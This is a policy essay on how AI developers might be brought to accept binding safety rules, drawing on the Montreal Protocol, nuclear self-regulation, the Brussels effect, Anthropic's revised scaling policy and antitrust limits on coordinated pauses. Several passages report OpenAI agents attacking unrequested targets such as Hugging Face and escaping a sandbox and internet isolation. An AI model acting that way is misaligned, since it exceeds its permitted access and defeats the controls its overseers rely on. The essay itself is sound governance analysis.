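High participation is not enough. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty must attract members, make them comply and require large changes from them, all at once. Negotiators who improve one of these often weaken another. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions in industrialised countries, could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. When the United States withdrew, the other countries needed Canada, Japan and Russia, and relaxed those three countries' limits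 to persuade them to ratify. A minimum participation condition can therefore give the last countries to join a great deal of bargaining power. Canada ratified, but in 2006 its emissions were still far above its limit.

Not every country has to join, either. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, thought a climate treaty needed all the major emitters but could work without small emitters such as Andorra. The AI equivalent of a major emitter is a country that has a developer at or near the frontier, or the chips and power stations to host one. Few countries qualify today. Barrett also recommended separate deals for concentrated industries such as aluminium, where ten companies made more than half of the world's output. Frontier AI is at least as concentrated as the aluminium industry was then.

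### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful treaty of this kind dealt with chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. DuPont then had more than half of US capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). The company promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile it lobbied against regulation and warned of the cost to the US economy.

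Consumers turned against aerosols, and in 1978 the US government banned most CFC aerosols despite DuPont's opposition. European governments mostly rejected this approach, and European producers kept selling CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. DuPont kept opposing new controls, and from 1980 it urged that any further ones be international, according to Smith's (1998) study of the company's ethics.

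The partial controls reduced world CFC production for about a decade, so the claim that such controls don't work was false for that period. DuPont's figures show that production fell and stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. By 1986, leakage and growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had brought it back to its old level.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's scientists ran new projections in mid-1986 and found that continued growth in CFCs would do serious damage. That September DuPont endorsed a worldwide limit, saying that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It estimated that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if governments provided an incentive.

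Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven countries or regional organisations had ratified it and they together accounted for two thirds of world CFC consumption in 1986 (*Article 16*, reproduced by UNEP, the UN's environment agency). The second condition mattered more, because countries that used more than a third of the world's CFCs could keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it, but enough of them ratified in time.

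The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Developing countries that used little could wait ten years longer. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop importing products containing them, such as refrigerators. From 1993, members had to count any CFCs they exported to non-members as their own consumption. A non-member could keep trading if it proved that it obeyed the limits.

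Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement only a partial solution. In London in June 1990, members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and rich countries set up a fund to cover poorer countries' compliance costs. By 2009 they had paid more than $2.5 billion into it. Participation became almost universal, and Barrett notes that members never had to impose the trade restrictions.

People still disagree about why DuPont changed its position on CFCs. The company says it followed the science. In February 1988 it told US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. In March an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed money that week. In the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*,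 the environmental lawyer David Doniger called the decision late but better than none.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that money mattered a great deal. CFCs were a cheap commodity with thin profits, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that while they could still buy CFCs, so only regulation could create a market for substitutes. DuPont also believed that strict American rules were coming anyway and preferred a weaker international regime. Its support depended on assurances that the treaty would not favour European producers. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, describes the treaty as a "best-case scenario" for CFC makers and contrasts the CFC phase-out with the much slower phase-out of the pesticide methyl bromide under the same treaty.

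DuPont's spending suggests that it did not already have a secret substitute, though that was a popular theory among its European rivals at the time. Smith found that, as a share of sales, DuPont spent less than half its usual rate on research into substitutes until 1988, after governments had signed. The new science probably explains the timing of the March 1988 announcement, since nothing in the market had changed in those few weeks. DuPont could afford to act on the science because substitutes might be profitable and CFCs were only about 2% of its sales.

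DuPont did not control what followed. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water instead of buying DuPont's substitutes, and Congress taxed DuPont's windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes. A company that asks for regulation out of self-interest may still get more than it wanted.

DuPont's history supports the claim that companies are more willing to accept regulation when it also binds their rivals. The company fought controls that bound only American firms but accepted controls that bound its rivals too. The claim that regulation needs such broad coverage to pass has less support, since the 1978 aerosol ban went ahead against DuPont's wishes.

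Some of this carries over to AI. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production, so negotiators knew whom they had to bind. Governments could also copy the trade restrictions by blocking sales of advanced chips or cloud computing to developers in countries outside an agreement. If they exempted developers that proved they complied, as Montreal did for countries, a foreign developer could keep its access by accepting inspection.

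The largest difference between CFCs and frontier AI is that DuPont could stop selling one chemical and sell another that did the same job. A developer that has to pause has nothing to sell in place of the more capable model it would have built, and frontier models are nearly the whole business for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Safety requirements come closer to the CFC case than a pause does, because a developer that is already good at testing or security might profit from a rule that forced its rivals to catch up. Customs officers can also stop a refrigerator at a border much more easily than a model that people use over the internet. The Montreal Protocol gave industry more than a decade to make the first 50% cut, and AI developers may train several generations of models in that time.

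### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. The utilities that ran the country's other reactors feared that the public and the government would turn against them too. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Every US utility with a nuclear plant joined, although no law required it.

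The political scientist Joseph Rees explained why in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Each utility's future depended on the worst performer in the industry, because another serious accident anywhere might shut them all down. Even a well-run company had a selfish reason to care about badly run ones. INPO sent teams of experienced operators to every plant and graded what they found. It kept the grades from the public but showed them to the assembled chief executives, who could see which of their colleagues was putting the rest at risk.

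Insurance gave the utilities another reason to take part. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident cost more than a plant's own insurance would cover, every reactor operator in the country had to contribute. Devanney, a blogger who writes about nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks the utilities understood it only after Three Mile Island. INPO membership was voluntary in theory, but he says a plant outside INPO would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance. That would have been harder to ignore than a colleague's disappointment, because a utility could hardly run a reactor uninsured.

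Unlike INPO, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why this mattered. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the utility's board, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked best when a government could impose a harsher penalty.

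It is harder to say how much safer all this made the industry. Devanney credits INPO's inspectors and dismisses the NRC's as paper-pushers. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (Project on Government Oversight, 1996) also criticized the NRC, finding that it had left some high-priority safety problems open for nearly 20 years. But INPO and stricter federal rules arrived at about the same time, so neither account can separate their effects. It is clearer that INPO got complete coverage without a statute of its own, in an industry where the government already licensed every plant.

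Insurers might make frontier AI safer, because they have reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. They can charge careless companies more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or leave them to pay part of each loss. But an insured company has less to fear from an accident (moral hazard), and insurers that compete for customers may charge too little and ask too few questions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs these effects and concludes that insurers could reduce catastrophic risks from frontier AI, preferably through a single mutual insurer owned by the major developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer. He doesn't expect such a mutual to emerge by itself, and proposes that the law require developers to buy catastrophe cover and stop them from meeting the requirement with an insurer they own alone.

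AI developers resemble the utilities in one way, which is that a disaster at one company could bring harsh restrictions on all of them. Trout counts the industry's shared reputation among the things that individual developers have too little reason to protect. Companies that believed a rival's disaster could lead to restrictions on them would want their least careful rival inspected.

Other conditions were much more favourable in nuclear power. A reactor is too large to run secretly or move abroad to escape inspection. Reactor designs change little over decades, so an inspector's experience remains useful. Most utilities in 1979 also had local monopolies, so they could share what they knew about valves and control rooms without losing customers to one another. OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers, and an engineer from one who inspected the other's training methods would learn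 its most valuable secrets. An AI version of INPO would probably need independent inspectors and a government able to stop a developer that refused to admit them.

### When one market's rules spread

A government can sometimes change what companies do abroad without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the European Union, whose rules companies often follow worldwide. A company must meet those rules to sell in Europe, and if making a second version for other markets would cost more than it saved, the company sells the European version everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rule, often because their own exporters already comply and want local competitors to do the same.

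Bradford's explanation requires a large market, officials who can enforce the rules, and standards stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it hard to treat one market differently from the rest. When Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main privacy rights to customers around the world. Other companies' responses were also legal but did not spread the rule. Facebook changed its terms so that some 1.5 billion users outside Europe would not come under the law, and several American newspapers blocked European readers.

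The American aerosol ban failed to spread for similar reasons. Shipping CFCs was expensive relative to their price, so producers made them close to each large market. Producers could follow the ban in the United States and keep supplying aerosol makers in Europe.

Training a frontier model is much harder to divide between markets. A developer that has spent a billion dollars on one training run is unlikely to pay for a second, less careful run to serve countries with weaker rules. Requirements about how a company trains a model, tests it before release or protects its weights should therefore spread easily to other countries, as long as the company wants to sell in the market that imposes them. The EU AI Act depends partly on this effect. Requirements about what a finished model may do for users spread less easily, because a developer can switch a feature off in one region and leave it on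 elsewhere.

Developers can also delay a release in the stricter market or not release there at all. In July 2024, Meta said it would not offer its next models that handled images as well as text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A pause imposed only as a condition of sale would be the least likely rule to spread to other markets, because a developer could keep training and sell everywhere else in the meantime. The developer would lose more revenue if it gave up a larger market, but would lose nothing if it had no customers there.

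## How well have developers' voluntary commitments held?

A developer that makes a voluntary safety commitment takes on a burden that its rivals can avoid, so the record of these commitments directly tests the willingness claim. Since 2023, the leading developers have mostly kept promises that barely slowed their work, such as publishing safety policies. Their promises to stop or slow down have usually depended on what rivals do, and Anthropic withdrew the best-known such promise before having to act on it.

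### Early promises and their exits

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards, and it would pause development if it could not get them ready in time. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 includes filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of a model's weights.

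Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) included an exception from the start, and the second version broadened it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, describes the footnote that contained the exception. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever a rival passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then make the case to the US government for regulation.

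Other companies made similar promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say in them which risks they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. Each company set its own threshold, and nobody could penalise a company that ignored it. Williams and Freund counted only twelve companies with such frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic. On that count, at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published the framework they promised.

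In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

Because of these exits, a single developer that released a dangerous model without safeguards could give both Anthropic and OpenAI grounds to relax theirs. A law that bound only that developer would therefore do more good than you would expect from the developer's share of the industry, because it would also remove this reason for the other two to relax their safeguards.

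### What Anthropic dropped and kept in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. It also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of its current models, and it no longer committed on its own to RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights. The new policy also removed a requirement that Anthropic explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

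Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, its compliance officer, its anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and its yearly outside check on its main procedural commitments. It added a public list of non-binding goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and Anthropic must explain in them why it decided to go ahead. If it justifies that decision partly by arguing that it would add little risk to what other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

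The biggest change separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought every frontier developer should do. The table summarises both as of July, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
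| Replace the scarce experts needed to make new weapons of this kind | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and share warning signs with policymakers | The same argument, holding even against well-funded attackers, which probably means RAND Level 4 |
| Sabotage important work, including the training of its successors | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, and how the company monitors them, in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
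| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review of Risk Reports | A strong argument covering state-backed thieves, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row continuously. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that the company cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI as advanced as that in the last row. The two plans differ most where safety is most burdensome, as the willingness claim predicts.

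Some of Anthropic's commitments, set out in an appendix, depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic will follow the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Williams and Freund explain that it will adopt the stronger safeguards only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. If it has strong evidence that a rival's safeguards work better, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable.

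The old policy also depended on rivals, but it started with strong safeguards and lowered them only if a rival fell short. If every developer followed it, none would have a reason to lower its safeguards first, and all would keep them strong. If every developer followed the new policy, each would start with weaker safeguards and wait for the others, so all could keep them weak until one developer gained a clear lead. Both outcomes can last in an assurance game, and where the players start may decide which one they get. The old policy was closer to starting safely and then copying one's rival, a strategy that did well in Han and colleagues' long races.

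Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July, changing some thresholds but not this structure. In February, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, the threshold was crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic may therefore have to decide fairly soon whether it has reached the point where its own plan and its recommendations differ most.

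### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics replied

The company mainly argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. Tests of dangerous capabilities had been ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. It said the federal government had shown little interest in safety, and that some safeguards might be impossible for any company alone. RAND described its Security Level 5, designed to withstand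 the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

Only part of this supports the willingness claim. A law binding every developer would not make a biology test less ambiguous, nor would it supply the technology and government help that Level 5 security still requires. But broad coverage could make one expensive safeguard, protecting model weights, cheaper. Anthropic's policy notes that developers inside a credible safety regime would not have to guard against one another stealing their weights, so each could prepare for fewer attackers.

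Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise to pause. An actual pause would have attracted attention and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report admitting high risk is unlikely to do so. They also worried that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would weaken them without adding anything in return. And many people had believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic had failed to correct them.

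Williams and Freund became more positive on reflection. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exit, or dropped it openly. Using the exit would have tempted the company to understate the danger. The old thresholds created a similar temptation, because declaring that a model had crossed one could trigger a costly pause. Williams and Freund preferred honesty about the limits, and had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

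Their remaining criticisms are harder to answer by pointing to rivals. Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, or board approval before releasing especially capable models, and neither would have been much of a burden. It still sets most of its own goals and assesses its own progress. They also argued that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. The company has since published detailed proposals for legislation, which partly meets that objection.

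Dropping a promise before it takes effect is weaker evidence that voluntary commitments fail than breaking one under pressure. No leading developer has publicly reached the point where its policy required a long pause while its rivals kept developing. Still, the company with the most detailed promise to pause decided that it could not expect to keep that promise on its own.

### Nine hours on 12 September

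On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI development to slow down because it had recently accelerated and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI might go wrong. But he wrote that an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk.

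His plan separates what a company can do alone, without losing much ground to rivals, from what requires coordination. Anthropic immediately committed to taking in embedded evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Next, developers in democratic countries would coordinate, with help from governments, on common limits to the speed of progress. A third step would involve authoritarian countries. The evaluators might find reasons to slow down, but their presence alone would not delay a company by months.

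According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through. Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

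Late that night David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

A firm that sincerely wanted a joint limit could still fail Sacks's test, because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, it might refuse to slow down alone. Failing the test therefore wouldn't distinguish it from a firm that wanted rules only to hurt smaller competitors. Passing would be stronger evidence, since a long slowdown would cost an insincere firm a lot of money. Altman partly accepted the challenge. He welcomed a federal framework but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start, and that it would also host embedded evaluators.

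The statements soon led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs argued that the companies had agreed to coordinate a slowdown, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They want to represent other subscribers across the country. They did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

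### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint commitment that six companies had signed at the White House. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Amodei for Anthropic. OpenAI's signatory was its president, Greg Brockman.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the four parts of the one-page text. Under the accord, companies should have internal controls that track what their models can do in sensitive fields such as biology, check whether the models meet safety requirements, and stop them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run the controls, and an outside auditor should check that they work. An independent board committee should read the auditor's reports and oversee any repairs. The companies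 also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

Deutscher pointed out that the signatories had implemented several of the measures before they signed, and that such measures sometimes fail. For example, the model behind the Hugging Face attack had got past an OpenAI mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force or penalties and does not limit the speed of development. According to Basu, it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so it does not rule out stricter rules. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

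Six companies signed even though Microsoft and the main Chinese developers did not, so developers will evidently accept a light commitment when some of their rivals stay outside it. This is evidence against the most general form of the willingness claim. But the accord required so little that the signing is not evidence of how developers would respond to expensive rules.

### What developers have done alone

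By November, embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. The company has also introduced a 14-day waiting period and delayed a training run. Two weeks is short enough that a developer might gain from waiting even if its rivals did not, as with a mild rule in the two-firm game. Delaying a training run can set a developer back more, depending on the length of the delay, because every later model may also be late.

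OpenAI has also stopped work on its own. On 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents again escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. This is probably the clearest counterexample to the idea that developers stop only if their rivals do. But both pauses followed visible failures at OpenAI. A developer whose agents have just escaped has reasons to stop that its rivals lack, including lawsuits and the risk of another escape. A pause to prevent dangers that have not yet appeared would be stronger evidence that developers will stop without their rivals.

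OpenAI also postponed its stock market flotation, which Altman said would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and that on the day of the White House accord it announced products designed to let AI act more persistently and independently. The delay may protect OpenAI's managers from some shareholder pressure, but it has not obviously slowed the technology.

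Amodei believes that adopting safety practices before other companies do can be worthwhile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that once a few had done so, other companies became much more interested in those practices, and that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He calls this a race to the top, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

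There is some evidence that developers copy each other's safety practices. Within months of Anthropic's first safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. OpenAI also promised to take in embedded evaluators on the same day Amodei proposed them. Practices spread this way when the benefits to hiring and reputation outweigh the drawbacks, which may be the case for safety frameworks and evaluators. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that it did not expect recruits and customers to make up for months of lost progress.

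### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Developers that would slow down together but not alone could agree to do so, but that agreement may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. They treat some kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without considering the benefits. These normally include agreements between competitors to limit output, as well as price fixing.

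Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett for coordinated pausing. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would stop work on similar models until everyone had suitable precautions. A joint pause looks a lot like a limit on output, and the legal risk depends on how the companies arrange it.

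| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when any of them fails a test | High, because a court may condemn it per se |
| Each developer separately contracts with the same auditor, and all pause when the auditor reports a failure | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
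| A law requires the pause | None |

The September lawsuit depends on whether there was an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have refused to find a conspiracy when companies merely watch and follow one another. Publicly agreeing with a rival's essay seems closer to that than to a contract, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case. But a lawsuit can deter cooperation even if it fails. Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust cases, and a company that loses one can owe three times the damage it caused.

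Much joint safety work carries less antitrust risk. Felstead thinks courts would probably allow developers to test each other's models or share reports of accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise concludes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than people might assume from the argument over a waiver.

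A slowdown is harder to defend even under the rule of reason, because safety is not a benefit to competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected the public from unsafe work. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing AI safety against lost competition, while others thought existing law was adequate.

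### Proposed remedies

Felstead suggests amending a 1993 law on joint research. The law protects registered research ventures from being automatically ruled illegal and limits their liability to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could add an exception for safety pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers. Another option is a narrow exemption for sharing information about risks, modelled on Congress's 2015 exemption for cybersecurity. That would protect conversations about a dangerous model, but not necessarily an agreement to delay it.

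The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they could issue new ones that cover AI safety. A group of developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which officials say how they would respond to a particular plan. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption, but many welcomed guidance or such letters. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance also does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, a weakness that the September lawsuit illustrates.

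Amodei had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", which implies that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose other ways to organise safety talks.

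A developer that would slow down only if its rivals did needs either a law that binds them or an antitrust exemption that lets it make a deal with them, so asking for both is not in itself suspicious. But the two are not equally good for the public. With an exemption, the companies would choose the limits themselves, and they could use a slowdown to save money or keep out newcomers. An exemption also would not oblige Microsoft or Moonshot to join, or make any member keep its word unless the agreement had penalties. A statutory pause would bind every developer within its reach, and companies would not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

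## Which developers want binding rules, and is their support self-serving?

A developer that cannot legally agree with its rivals to slow down can still ask for a law that slows everyone. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of one another. In *AI leaders beg*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) contrasted this with businesses' usual habit of fighting limits on competition. But the three companies want different rules, and a company that wants regulation in general may still oppose a particular bill. Critics suspect the leaders want rules mainly for their own benefit.

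### What the companies ask the law to do

Anthropic has published the most detailed proposals. In the essay that accompanied its policy framework in June 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had previously asked only for transparency laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear, and he wanted the government to regulate frontier models as it regulates aircraft.

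Under this proposal, a qualified outside body would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Officials could block or reverse a release only because of these four dangers, and with protections against political favouritism. Amodei thought tougher rules might be necessary if AI came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft.

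Anthropic's framework adds penalties that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if their developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. It would therefore fully cover a start-up that spends heavily but has almost no sales. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would leave such a company in its lowest tier.

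In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a limit on the overall pace of frontier development. He still opposed stopping development, which he called infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The speed limit is the newest idea. According to VandeHei and Allen, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors faster and faster. The government could block training as well as release.

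Suppose each new model takes 12 months of unaided work, but the current model doubles the speed of that work and each new model doubles it again. The next three models then arrive after 6, 9 and 10.5 months. If the developer must wait three months before using each finished model, and relies on the older one in the meantime, they arrive after 6, 10.5 and 13.5 months. The wait causes little delay while progress is slow, but much more once each model greatly speeds up work on its successor.

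With a wait of only half a month, roughly equivalent to Anthropic's own 14-day wait, the third model would arrive after 11 months. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company delayed training its next model by six weeks or more, from November to January. Anthropic will therefore accept a short wait while its rivals have none, but wants a law before it accepts a long one, as the willingness claim predicts. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

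A waiting period would be hard to enforce without some of his other proposals. Nobody outside a company can see when it uses a new model on its own research, but an embedded evaluator could.

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI becomes, whereas Anthropic's wait would slow its development. In a memo published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The proposal would require tests that can show when a developer has reached a threshold, but tests of dangerous capabilities have often given ambiguous results.

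Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. The principle is not yet a rule, but Hassabis had published a more concrete plan earlier in the year. He, Altman and Amodei all supported independent testing, and Constantin found that all three also wanted a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to dangerous models.

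| Company | Main requirements | Who enforces | Effect on state law | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside tests for four dangers; since November, also embedded evaluators and a 60- to 90-day wait | The federal government, with power to block a model | Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework | Exempt if they fall below the computing threshold or below both financial thresholds |
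| OpenAI | Outside tests before release; since November, also shared capability limits | A single US-led body | Prefers one system to a patchwork of state rules | Exempt unless they build one of the most powerful models |
| Google DeepMind | Outside tests before release; since November, also a global pact on human control | A single US-led body | Prefers one system to a patchwork of state rules | Exempt unless they build one of the most powerful models |

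Other companies have said less or have opposed such rules. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation", which does not commit Microsoft to any particular rule. Musk backed the general direction of Amodei's September essay, but that does not disprove a prediction, quoted in Scientific American earlier in the year, that he "would never slow down".

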